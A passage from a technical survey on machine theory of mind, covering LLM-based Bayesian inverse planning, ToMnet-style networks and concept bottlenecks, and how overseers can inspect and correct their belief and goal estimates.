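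Zhang, Jin and colleagues also turned the food-truck scenarios into text and compared AutoToM's probabilities with the original participants' ratings. The correlation was 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, against 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o alone. But they used only one scenario from each of the seven types, so the test does not cover differences within a type, where the hand-written model had done badly on desires.

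### Handing over less

Gelpí and colleagues used a language model to write the hypotheses and estimate the action probabilities, but they chose in advance which kind of mental state the hypotheses would describe. In their version of the lunch problem, an agent starts in a room where it can see only a Chinese restaurant. It walks through a second room to a third, where it can see whether the Japanese restaurant is open, and then turns back and eats Chinese food. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes. At each step, it estimated how likely each possible move was under each hypothesis, and the program used these estimates to update the probabilities of the hypotheses.

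If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk suggests an agent who likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The method gave that hypothesis a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly, and 11.9 per cent when told to work through the same steps in a single reply. If the Japanese restaurant is open, the same walk makes little sense for an agent with firm tastes, and the method lowered the probability to 0.3 per cent. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, mistaking what it ended up eating for what it liked best.

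A reader can check how the probabilities changed as the agent moved, as well as the final figure. They changed most when the agent turned back from the Japanese restaurant, which is the move that ought to matter most. The hypotheses need more care, because they are sentences and their meanings can overlap, unlike the rows of the café table. One of the 20 was that the agent chooses at random, and another was that it is not picky and will probably take the most convenient option. When the program divides the probability among several similar hypotheses, a reader who looks only for the highest one could miss the conclusion they share.

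Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues hand over less still. The variables in their planner are fixed, the question supplies the competing explanations, and language models mainly estimate how likely each action is. The difficulty is that large language models have broad knowledge but no special training in this task, while training the largest ones is expensive. So they trained a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and used it to correct a large one:

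corrected probability ∝ large model × (trained small model ÷ untrained small model)

If training has doubled the small model's probability for "opens the fridge", the formula doubles the large model's weight on that action before rescaling. The planner scored 81.3 per cent on MMToM-QA, 4.6 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. Without special training, increasing the model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 65.2 to 69.4 per cent. But the training and test videos come from the same household simulator, so part of the gain may come from learning how simulated people search kitchens, which would not help with a real customer.

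### What the person could have known

Each of these systems can fail because the language model reads all of Sally's story, including the parts she missed, and those parts may affect its estimate of what she believes. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, tested for this with 50 stories in four versions each. The versions vary which of two places an object moves to and whether a character sees the move. A character who misses the move should keep the old belief, wherever the object went.

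AutoToM, using GPT-4o, correctly answered 99 per cent of the questions about where the object really was, but only 57.5 per cent of those about where the character thought it was. It got all four versions of a story right in 18 per cent of cases. GPT-4o alone did about as well on the belief questions, at 57 per cent, but got all four versions right in only 6 per cent of cases.

Liao and colleagues' proposed system, PIP-ToM, keeps AutoToM's style of inference but controls which evidence can affect each score. It stores a separate record of what each character saw, did, said and heard, with the source of each item. An event can change a score only if the character had access to it, it came from a suitable source, and it bears on the mental state in question. Suppose Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge when she has information that it isn't. PIP-ToM records this as something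 Mary said and does not update the carrot's location. Because the remark conflicts with what Mary knows, PIP-ToM treats it as evidence that she wants to hinder him.

Supporting evidence multiplies the language model's score for a hypothesis by a factor above 1, though the score can't exceed 1. Contradicting evidence multiplies it by a factor below 1, and missing evidence leaves it unchanged. So a cabinet that Michael has searched and found empty is evidence against the carrot being there, but a cabinet he has never opened is not.

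On the 50 stories, PIP-ToM answered 98.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly. When Liao and colleagues removed the separate records, it still answered every question correctly when the character had seen the object being moved, but only 22 per cent when the character had not. All 78 wrong answers gave the object's real location.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on three established benchmarks. MuMA-ToM covers pairs of people who talk and may help or hinder each other. Hi-ToM includes questions about what one character believes another character thinks.

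| System | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 63.6 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4 | 73.8 | 87.0 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 76.6 | 55.3 | 6.5 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| People | 93.5 | 93.0 | – |

GPT-5.4 on its own beats AutoToM with GPT-4o on two of the three tests, so a newer language model can provide much of the improvement that the procedure gave an older one. On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 answered 98 per cent of the belief questions correctly but only 49.7 per cent of the goal questions, no better than guessing between the two options. PIP-ToM raised the goal score to 91.3 per cent. This comparison does not include the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

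Belief questions may also need less inference than their name implies. In a further experiment, Liao and colleagues answered questions by matching each option against the character's record wherever possible. This method answered 290 of the 300 belief questions in MMToM-QA, all correctly. On the goal questions where matching was possible, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the full Bayesian calculation. The belief result is mostly good for oversight, because a person can check a record of what a customer saw much more easily than a chain of probabilities.

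However, PIP-ToM brings back some of the manual work, because it relies on rules adapted to each type of question, and a new type of mental state may need new rules. It also starts from an ordered record of events, and nobody has tested how well it works when that record contains mistakes.

### Minds written as programs or sentences

A language model can also write out the other agent as a computer program. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the person is going or why. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model what an agent has done so far and has it write many short Python programs that would behave the same way. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. If a program predicts the action the agent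 took, ROTE multiplies its weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. If the program predicts a different action, ROTE multiplies its weight by ε divided by the number of other actions available.

In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. Programs for tidying the bedroom and programs for putting toys on the living-room chairs fit this action equally well. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, nearly all the weight goes to the second group.

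Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and asked 25 others to predict each person's next action. ROTE predicted these actions about as accurately as the human observers did, and better than AutoToM or a network trained to imitate behaviour, although the language models in this comparison were small. People were better at predicting the patrol and pink-block routines. Once ROTE has generated its programs, it can run them many steps ahead with little computation. The programs kept some of their accuracy when the same agent appeared on a new map.

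ROTE is attractive to an overseer because its language model only proposes programs and does not score them. Anyone can rerun a program to check whether it predicted the action. The overseer can also read the program's conditions and try it on a situation that has not happened yet. But ROTE predicts only actions. Jha and colleagues suggest that if a belief is just a disposition to act, a program's internal states amount to beliefs. That does not help the assistant outside the café, because "walk past the café and enter the tea house" fits equally well a woman who wants tea and a woman who thinks the café is shut.

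Plain sentences can express that difference. ThoughtTracing, a method by Kim and colleagues that Liao and colleagues tested, keeps a set of written hypotheses about what a person is thinking and reweights them as the person perceives and does more. With GPT-4o it reached 58.1 per cent on MMToM-QA. A reader can follow such hypotheses without training and compare them with what the person says, but nobody can execute a sentence to see which action it predicts. A language model has to estimate how well the sentence fits the behaviour, and the reader has to trust that estimate.

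### Readable tables, opaque likelihoods

The same problem affects every system here that uses a language model to estimate likelihoods. An overseer can read all the variables, hypotheses and posterior probabilities, and can redo the multiplication, but can't look up the reason for each likelihood. In AutoToM, for example, a likelihood is the probability that a neural network will answer "A", whereas in the hand-written models of the previous section it was based on things the overseer could check, such as the length of a detour or the value of β.

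Some errors are still easy to see. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built a debugging tool that lists the facts and mental states behind an answer. In their example, AutoToM had extracted the wrong mental-state variables for a character called Kofi, and a user could spot and correct the mistake by comparing the list with the story. An overseer can also read the prompts, which contain assumptions they may want to dispute. One prompt includes the instruction "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's considered likely." Under another, the language model assumes that a person did not notice a change unless the text clearly says so. A customer who read about the cancellation on a station noticeboard would therefore probably appear in the table as unaware of it, and the high probability beside that entry would reflect the prompt's default more than anything she did.

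A skewed likelihood is harder to catch. In the café example, a woman who wants coffee and thinks the café is closed walks past with a probability of 0.9. If a language model supplied 0.5 instead, perhaps because people in its training stories usually try the door, the two explanations that had tied at 0.371 would shift to 0.444 for the tea drinker and 0.247 for the mistaken coffee drinker. Nothing in the table would look wrong. If the same skew recurred at five independent steps, the tea drinker would lead by about 19 to 1. An overseer would see a confident conclusion backed by five pieces of evidence, although all five came from the same error in the language model.

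AutoToM's stopping rule does not protect against this, because it rewards certainty and cannot measure correctness. An overconfident likelihood lowers the entropy, which raises the utility and ends the search before AutoToM considers earlier evidence that could count against the inference. An overseer also can't tell from the table's format how good the language model is, since InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, yields the same kind of table as GPT-4o. When Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM with InternVL3.5-8B, it scored 30.1 per cent on MuMA-ToM, whereas the model alone scored 47.8 per cent.

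Spot checks on ordinary cases can also mislead. Without its separate records, PIP-ToM was right every time about characters who had seen the object move. Similarly, if most customers know about a cancellation, a system that copies the facts into its record of their beliefs will usually be right, and an overseer who samples typical bookings will find few errors. Most of its errors will involve the customers who don't know, whom the belief entry is meant to help.

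An overseer can look for such errors by running matched pairs of cases, as in the 50 stories. In one pair, the customer's record would be identical except that she opened the cancellation notice in only one version, and the entry for her belief should change. In another pair, only her name or age would differ, and the entry should stay the same unless somebody can explain why age should matter. If the entry does change, the overseer can compare the likelihoods term by term to find the one that changed. This shows where the bias entered the calculation, but not why the language model produced it.

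## Neural networks trained to predict other agents

A neural network can learn to predict other agents without the named variables, such as "belief" and "goal", that AutoToM and similar systems start from. It forms its own description of each agent from examples of behaviour, and an overseer has to find out afterwards what that description contains. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced the founding design, ToMnet (short for "theory of mind network"), in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). ToMnet is small by current standards and observed only artificial agents in mazes, but researchers still use it as a baseline, and few later papers have looked as closely at what a person can read from such a network.

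### How ToMnet works

ToMnet observes an agent in several mazes and then predicts what the same agent will do in a new one. Its *character net* reads the earlier episodes, each of which records the maze and the agent's action at every step. It turns each episode into a vector and adds the vectors together:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N)

The sum is the character embedding, which has the same length however many episodes there are. The *mental state net* takes the character embedding and what the agent has done so far in the current maze, and produces another embedding, e_mental. The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit.

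Training adjusts all three nets together to reduce the errors in these predictions. Each training example may involve a different agent, and ToMnet never receives the agent's type or rewards. It therefore has to learn to characterize a new agent quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. The network's weights come to hold what the training agents have in common, much like the prior in the café table, and the embeddings hold what is particular to one agent, much like the posterior. ToMnet makes its prediction in a single pass through the network, without planning separately for every hypothesis.

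### From random agents to trained ones

In the first experiment, agents picked one of five actions at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. A number α controlled how lopsided those probabilities were. With α at 0.01 an agent nearly always took the same action, and with α at 3 its choices were far more mixed. The best possible prediction is known in this case. If an agent has taken action a on nₐ of n occasions, Bayes' rule gives:

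P(next action is a) = (α + nₐ) / (5α + n)

Seeing an agent move left once therefore raises the probability that it will move left next from 0.20 to 0.96 when α is 0.01, but only to 0.25 when α is 3. ToMnet's estimates came close to the Bayesian ones, although nobody had given it the formula. Its predictions were worse when the new agents came from a population with a different α from the one it was trained on. Similarly, a network trained on commuters who always take the same train would treat one booking as strong evidence of which train a new person will take next. An overseer could not look up the network's assumption that people repeat their choices, as they could look up P(g) in the café table.

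The next agents pursued goals in mazes, each an 11-by-11 grid with some walls and four coloured objects. An agent strongly preferred one object, received a small penalty for every step and planned the best route. Seeing even a single step from each of a few earlier mazes improved ToMnet's predictions. The researchers then made the penalty 50 times larger for a fifth of the agents, and these mostly went to the nearest object. After one episode in which an agent took a long route to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would usually take a nearby object again, whatever the colour. An assistant has to make the same distinction between a customer who prefers the ten o'clock train and one who books the first train on the list.

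The third set of agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). Some were blind but had a memory, some saw a 5-by-5 window around them but had no memory, and the rest had both. They earned the most by reaching a subgoal first and then their preferred object. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of another 120 that it had not trained on. Each group of 120 came from 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers turned each network into four agents by relabelling the objects it saw.

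The table gives ToMnet's error on the new agents (lower is better). In the last two rows, the researchers gave the prediction net an embedding from a different example.

| Embeddings supplied | Next action | Object consumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, with the wrong character | 1.69 | 0.78 |
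| Both, with the wrong mental state | 1.20 | 0.23 |

Giving all five actions equal probability would score 1.61 in the first column, so using the wrong character embedding was worse than guessing at random. The swap shows that the predictions depend on the embeddings, and it gives a rough idea of what the embeddings contain. Predictions of which object an agent ended up with depended mostly on the character embedding, while predictions of its next action depended heavily on both embeddings.

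### Reading the embeddings

In the experiment with goal-seeking agents, a character embedding of two numbers was enough, so the researchers could plot each agent as a dot. When they coloured the dots by preferred object, they saw four clear groups, which were still visible when ToMnet had learned to predict only the next action.

Training went poorly when the embedding of each reinforcement-learning agent had only two numbers. Eight numbers gave good predictions, but Rabinowitz and colleagues found it hard to see any structure in them. They suspected that the deep prediction net could use a tangled embedding, and nothing in the training encouraged a tidy one.

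Their remedy was a variational information bottleneck, which penalises the network for the amount of information in its embeddings. For each of the eight numbers, the character net now outputs a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the prediction net receives a random draw from it. Training adds a penalty to the prediction error:

penalty = β · D_KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution for this agent, and p is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which is the same for every agent. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. For normal distributions it equals:

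D_KL(q ‖ p) = ½ · Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a divergence of zero but carries no information about the agent. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 places the agent precisely and has a divergence of about 3.8, so using it lowers the network's total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than β times that amount. The researchers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01 during training and applied the same kind of penalty to the mental-state embedding.

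With the penalty, four of the eight character numbers collapsed to the standard normal distribution and went unused. Two of the other four separated the three kinds of agent, and two separated agents by preferred object. Blind agents' behaviour cannot show a preference, and their preference numbers also stayed at the standard normal, which correctly represents the preference as unknown.

The sighted agents without memory unexpectedly split into two clusters. To find out why, Rabinowitz and colleagues fed the centre of each cluster to the prediction net and compared the predicted movements. Agents in one cluster went round the maze clockwise and those in the other anticlockwise. They had learned the two classic rules for getting through a maze without memory, keeping a hand on the left wall or on the right.

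An overseer could apply this procedure to a travel assistant by logging its customer embeddings, looking for clusters and comparing the predictions for each. This might reveal a habit that no one had thought to list as a hypothesis, which an inverse-planning module with a fixed list cannot do. Naming the cluster would be harder. The researchers could colour the dots because they knew each agent's type and favourite object, and wall-following is easy to recognise in a maze, but a cluster of customers who book late trains might reflect what they want, what they don't know, or both. The penalty makes an embedding smaller, but it doesn't require each remaining number to match one human concept.

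### Objects that move out of sight

To see whether ToMnet could predict an agent with a false belief, the researchers built a version of the Sally–Anne test into the maze. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly swapping places. The agent could see the swap only if it happened within its field of view, while ToMnet always saw the whole maze.

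In hand-made test cases, an agent saw its preferred blue object, walked away from it to the subgoal and would then normally turn back. The agent became much less likely to turn back if a swap moved the blue object within two squares of it, but its next move did not change if the swap happened further away. ToMnet predicted this pattern for new agents, even though it had no variable for what an agent had seen.

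ToMnet was less exact when the researchers measured all the swaps that could occur in ordinary mazes. A swap outside the window had no effect on the real agent's next move, but its effect on ToMnet's predictions declined only gradually with distance. ToMnet therefore predicted some reaction to changes the agent could not have seen. In the travel case, that would mean treating a customer as slightly aware of a cancellation she could not have known about.

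ToMnet gave similar results when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this the most surprising result and attribute it to the training data rather than to any special feature of the design. A network can learn that agents act on outdated information just by watching competent agents that cannot see everything.

### A belief output

ToMnet's ordinary outputs describe behaviour, so they reveal little about beliefs that won't soon affect what the agent does. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore added a belief output. For each of five objects, including the subgoal, it gives a probability for every square in the maze and one for the object being absent.

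The observed agents also had an extra output, trained to estimate where every object was, which gave ToMnet examples of beliefs to learn from. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. It correctly predicted that agents with smaller fields of view would report more false beliefs, but it again blurred the boundary between what an agent could and could not see.

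The reports did not drive the agents' actions. Each agent's report and action were computed separately from the same internal memory, so overwriting the report to place the blue object in another corner would not have changed where the agent walked. ToMnet has the same limitation, because its belief output and action output branch off from shared layers and neither feeds the other. If an overseer changed the predicted belief from "basket" to "box", ToMnet's prediction about where Sally will look would stay the same. In an inverse-planning model, the prediction would change because the planner takes the belief as an input.

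Rabinowitz and colleagues give two reasons why this method probably won't scale. The first is that it needs records of what other agents believe, and people reveal much less about their beliefs than artificial agents that report them at every step. A learner might instead use its access to some of its own mental states, but that data could be biased and noisy. The second is that no one can train an output for every subject on which a person might have a belief. Five objects in a small maze take 610 probabilities, and a rail customer has beliefs about timetables, prices, platforms and when her family will eat. The researchers suggest an embedding of a person's beliefs that a system could query as needed. An overseer could read the answers, but the beliefs themselves would again be stored in an unlabelled vector.

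### Later designs

In ToMnet, the character embedding is an extra input to the prediction net. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses it to set the weights of two of the prediction net's layers, so each observed agent in effect gets its own predictor. The paper tests this design, Trait-ToM, on 32 types of agent that look for a coloured key and then the matching door. The types differ in preferred colour, field of view and whether they search at random or by testing guesses. For the agents that test guesses, Trait-ToM identified the current intention (find, go to or pick up) 82 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for ToMnet.

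Those figures come from training on all types at once. When the networks were trained on one type at a time, without returning to earlier types, Trait-ToM scored 55 or 56 per cent and ToMnet 47 or 53, depending on the order. An assistant that learns from customers as they arrive could have the same difficulty. The generated weights formed clusters by search strategy and field of view, although neither was used as a training label. Again, someone needed the labels to recognise the clusters.

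Nguyen and colleagues also built assistants that act on these predictions. One works out the best action for the agent's predicted goal, compares it with the action it expects the agent to take, and steps in only if the two differ. Under the same rule, the travel assistant would have warned the woman about her cancelled train. Agents whose door had moved reached it more often with help than without, and more often when the assistant used Trait-ToM's predictions than when it used ToMnet's.

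*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) used 75 recordings of human players searching a damaged building for injured victims in the video game Minecraft. Hand-written rules keep a map of what the player has seen. The only neural network in the system predicts the player's intended destination from this map, and a route-finding algorithm turns that destination into movements.

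Oguntola and colleagues used concept whitening to make that network readable. This technique aligns chosen directions inside the network with named concepts. One of their ten concepts was "critical victim in field of view". Others represented what the experimenters had told the player, since some players did not know that beeps signalled a nearby victim. If a concept indicating that the player did not know this were strongly active when the player was about to pass a door, an assistant could explain the beeps.

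With all ten concepts, accuracy in predicting the next room or victim rose from 73 to 84 per cent. It was 69.2 per cent without the concepts for players' knowledge and 41.2 per cent with only the three field-of-view concepts. The test set had only about 15 recordings, but a drop of that size suggests that a poor list of concepts can make a module's predictions much worse. An overseer who wants readable directions in a network therefore has to choose them as carefully as they would choose an inverse planner's list of goals.

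Researchers can also name a network's parts without any such alignment. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a network with three layers of hidden variables called beliefs, desires and intentions. Each layer depends on the ones before it, and all three are used to predict where a pedestrian is going. The data were 100,000 simulated walks by 100 agents on a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations, with 30 per cent of the walks kept for testing. The table gives the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

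| Model | After 25% of the walk | After 95% of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Bayesian model | 0.956 | 0.420 |
| ToMnet | 0.858 | 0.718 |
| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.102 |

HiVAE's score is far better than ToMnet's, but it hardly changes during the walk. A model that infers the destination from the route should improve as it sees more of the route, as the Bayesian model does, so HiVAE may be relying mostly on something else, such as regularities in the simulated trips. In a separate test, walkers had to pass close to their least favourite destination, and HiVAE gave it a low probability throughout. Doering and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of each walker's past preferences, yet they say that the current design treats all agents identically.

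A more basic problem with the layer called "beliefs" is that HiVAE is trained to reconstruct its input and predict the goal, and Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ties the three layers to actual mental states. The simulated walkers always took the shortest path to their goal, so there were no false beliefs for the layer to represent. All three layers together predicted better than one or two, but extra layers can improve a network's predictions regardless of what they are called.

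Other researchers now supply the labels during training. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, a ToMnet-style network learns to output named intentions, such as picking up an onion in the Overcooked kitchen. Much of the HiVAE team has since taken the same approach. Their later paper, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), describes embeddings like ToMnet's as opaque and notes that such designs offer no direct way to change a single belief or desire.

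### Shortcuts

A network may also predict an agent correctly without representing its mental states. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that training rewards a network only for its score, so if a simple rule scores as well as reasoning about minds, the network can learn the rule instead. They call such rules shortcuts. One of their examples is ToMnet's false-belief test, which a network could pass by combining positions and distances. For agents with a 5-by-5 window, the rule "ignore any change more than two squares from the agent" would be enough. Aru and colleagues say they have not shown that ToMnet uses such a shortcut.

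The gradual tailing-off in ToMnet's results could come from a rule based on distance or from an imprecise estimate of what the agent can see. When ToMnet was trained on agents with windows of several sizes, it adjusted its predictions to each agent's past behaviour. This rules out one fixed distance for all agents, but not a distance that varies by agent. Accurate predictions and tidy clusters don't show that a network represents a mind either. In *Theory of Machine Networks*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) trained a simplified ToMnet on simulated cars, and it predicted the movements of cars it had not encountered before and grouped the SUVs together.

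A better test uses situations in which the shortcut and the intended reasoning give different answers. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, point out that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how flexible its reasoning is. Their benchmark adapts experiments with infants. In one task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects trade places. A model that represents the agent's goal should predict that the agent will go to the same object in its new place, while a model that has learned the path should predict that the agent will return to the old place. The deep-learning models they tested did not show infant-like reasoning across the benchmark. The benchmark covers goals and preferences but not beliefs, so it cannot show whether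 ToMnet passed its false-belief test by a shortcut.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, report more encouraging evidence. They trained a small language model only on questions about what one character believed, then asked it what one character thought another believed. With three containers to choose from, the model was right between 56 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the complexity of the story, against 33 per cent for guessing. A rule that worked only for the training questions would not explain this. But a model that ignored the first character and answered with the second's belief would also sometimes be right, so chance is a lenient baseline.

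Aru and colleagues recommend examining the network's internals. Researchers can use probes to look for a part that represents the other agent's mental state, then remove that part and see whether the network still passes the test. If it does, either the network was using a shortcut or it did not need that part for the task.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model. They traced its answers to false-belief questions to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. One group, in the middle layers, tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The other, in later layers, retrieves the answer. The model uses the same mechanism for false photographs, such as a picture of the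 marble in Sally's basket taken before Anne moved it.

The model therefore does more than match the wording of familiar stories, but much of what it does is not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that it also performs some computations only for beliefs. An overseer who labelled the middle-layer heads "Sally's belief" would be mislabelling them, since they would respond in the same way to an out-of-date photograph.

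## Forcing predictions through named belief and goal variables

A designer can choose names for parts of a network before training, instead of leaving an overseer to name them afterward, when the names may not fit. The network must then estimate each named variable, such as what a customer wants or whether she knows about a cancellation, and pass those estimates to the part that makes the final prediction or decision. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) gives the example of a network that estimates joint spacing and the presence of bone spurs from a knee scan, then grades arthritis from those estimates alone.

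Grupen applies the idea to a policy, the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions. The bottleneck splits the policy into two steps:

ĉ = f(o)

π(a | o) = π_act(a | ĉ)

Here o is the observation, ĉ is the list of estimated concepts and a is the action. The observation does not appear in the second step, so it can affect the action only through ĉ. If the travel assistant worked this way, f might turn the customer's request and history into "wants to arrive by eight: 0.9" and "knows about the cancellation: 0.2", and π_act would choose a booking from those two numbers. An overseer could read the numbers, change one and rerun the second step.

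Training combines two losses:

L = L_RL + λ · L_C

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which is lower when the actions earn more reward. L_C measures how far the estimated concepts are from their true values, and λ sets its weight. Training therefore requires the true values, which a game or simulator can supply.

Inverse planning uses a hand-written planner for the second step, but here the network learns that step too. Training determines how much each named variable affects the action, and some may have very little effect.

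### Correcting robots that play tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained a team of defenders to keep attackers away from a goal by tagging them. Each defender had to estimate whether an attacker was in range, which attacker to pursue, the distance and direction of every attacker, and the attacking team's strategy (sweep left, sweep right or move at random). Of these five concepts, only the strategy resembles an intention. When the researchers fixed the strategy estimate at "left", the defenders shifted to the left to intercept.

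In the strict version of the policy, the action depended only on the five concepts. A looser version used only range, target and strategy, plus unnamed numbers that could carry any other information the policy needed. Training reduced the correlation between the unnamed numbers and the concepts so that the numbers would not duplicate them.

The table gives the defenders' win rates, as percentages, in two-against-two games. In the last column, a program with access to the true values corrected every wrong estimate at every step.

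| Setting | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No concepts | 19 | – |
| Simulation | Five concepts only | 83 | 84 |
| Simulation | Three concepts and unnamed numbers | 51 | 55 |
| Real robots | No concepts | 35 | – |
| Real robots | Five concepts only | 25 | 95 |
| Real robots | Three concepts and unnamed numbers | 10 | 0 |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the strict policy's error rate on the attackers' strategy rose from 7 to 53 per cent. Its second step still worked, so correcting the concepts raised the win rate from 25 to 95 per cent. Each real-world figure comes from only 20 games, but an increase that large is unlikely to be chance. Correction did not help the looser policy, which had no named entries for distance and direction. The policy without concepts did best before correction, but only because it had learned to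 drive in circles while constantly tagging.

Partial correction was less reliable. When the program corrected only distance and direction, the strict policy won 80 per cent of its real games. When it also corrected range and target, leaving only the strategy estimate uncorrected, the win rate fell to 60 per cent. Zabounidis and colleagues think this is partly because the extra corrections made the strategy estimate worse. An overseer who fixes only the entries that are easy to check could also make a system behave worse, because π_act learned to work with estimates that are usually right or wrong together.

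The list of concepts also has to be complete. Leaving out distance and direction, with no unnamed numbers to make up for them, cut the simulated win rate from 83 to 23 per cent. A designer who isn't sure the list is complete can allow unnamed numbers, but then loses some ability to correct the system.

### Teammates in a kitchen

Grupen also used corrections to find out whether agents rely on one another. In one set of experiments, two agents cook and deliver soup together. Each agent estimates both agents' positions and orientations, what they are carrying, and the state of the pots. Grupen trained several pairs, then overwrote each agent's estimates of its partner with uninformative values. The reward collapsed for a pair in which one agent filled the pot and the other served, but stayed the same for a pair in which each agent cooked on its own side of the kitchen. This difference might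 not have been visible from the original rewards alone.

Overwriting the estimates one at a time showed that the cooperating pair relied almost entirely on which way the partner was facing. The agents also estimated the partner's position, but overwriting that estimate made little difference. When Grupen trained new agents without the orientation concept, they came to rely on whether the partner was holding soup, so the list of concepts influenced which strategy the agents learned.

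The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing. Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates of itself and concluded that an agent had not been helping when this left the team's reward unchanged.

With λ at 0.5 or below, these policies earned about as much reward as the same network trained without the concept loss. Reward fell when λ rose above 0.75, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every environment except the simplest kitchen, because training favored estimating concepts over learning to act. A policy can therefore use readable concepts with little loss of performance, but only if the designer tunes λ.

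### Estimating desires and beliefs

Most of the concepts in these two studies are physical facts about other agents, such as where they are and what they are holding. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering and colleagues put desires and beliefs in the bottleneck instead. Their network predicts where a simulated pedestrian is going, so its second step produces a probability for each destination rather than an action.

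The simulated campus has 24 destinations, four for each of six desires: attending class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. Every destination is open, but an agent may believe that up to five are closed. On each trip, the agent picks a desire according to its fixed preferences, picks a destination for that desire from those it believes are open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its favourite café is closed will eat somewhere else.

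The network has three encoders, which summarise ten of the agent's past trips, its five most recent trips and the current trip so far. From the past trips, the network estimates π̂, the agent's preference for each of the 24 destinations. From the past and recent trips together, it estimates b̂, the probability that the agent believes each destination is open. If an agent used to visit a café often but has not gone lately, it may think the café is closed. The final part of the network, the goal head, then predicts the destination:

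p(goal) = GoalHead(π̂, b̂, z)

Here z summarises the current path in 64 unnamed numbers. Past and recent trips can affect the prediction only through the 48 named numbers in π̂ and b̂, but the prediction also uses z, so the design resembles the looser tag policy more than the strict one.

A missed visit is also a more reliable clue here than in real life. These agents' preferences never change, whereas a real customer who stops going to a café may no longer like the coffee. And because every destination is open, an agent can be wrong only by thinking that an open place is closed, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the woman whose train was cancelled.

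The simulator supplies the true desires and beliefs for training, which minimises:

L = L_goal + L_desire + 5 · L_belief

L_goal = −log p(true goal)

L_desire = Σⱼ πⱼ · log(πⱼ / π̂ⱼ)

L_belief = −(1/24) · Σⱼ wⱼ · [bⱼ · log b̂ⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) · log(1 − b̂ⱼ)]

The sums run over the 24 destinations, and π and b are the true values. The value bⱼ is 1 if the agent believes destination j is open and 0 if it believes j is closed. The weight wⱼ is 5 for destinations the agent believes are closed and 1 for the others, because only about 13.5 per cent of entries are closed.

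This weighting changes what b̂ means. A network that had learned nothing about individual agents would minimise L_belief by giving every destination a 44 per cent chance of being "believed closed", more than three times the true rate. The output would still represent belief, but an overseer would need to convert it to an ordinary probability to avoid greatly overestimating how often people are mistaken.

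### What the bottleneck adds to accuracy

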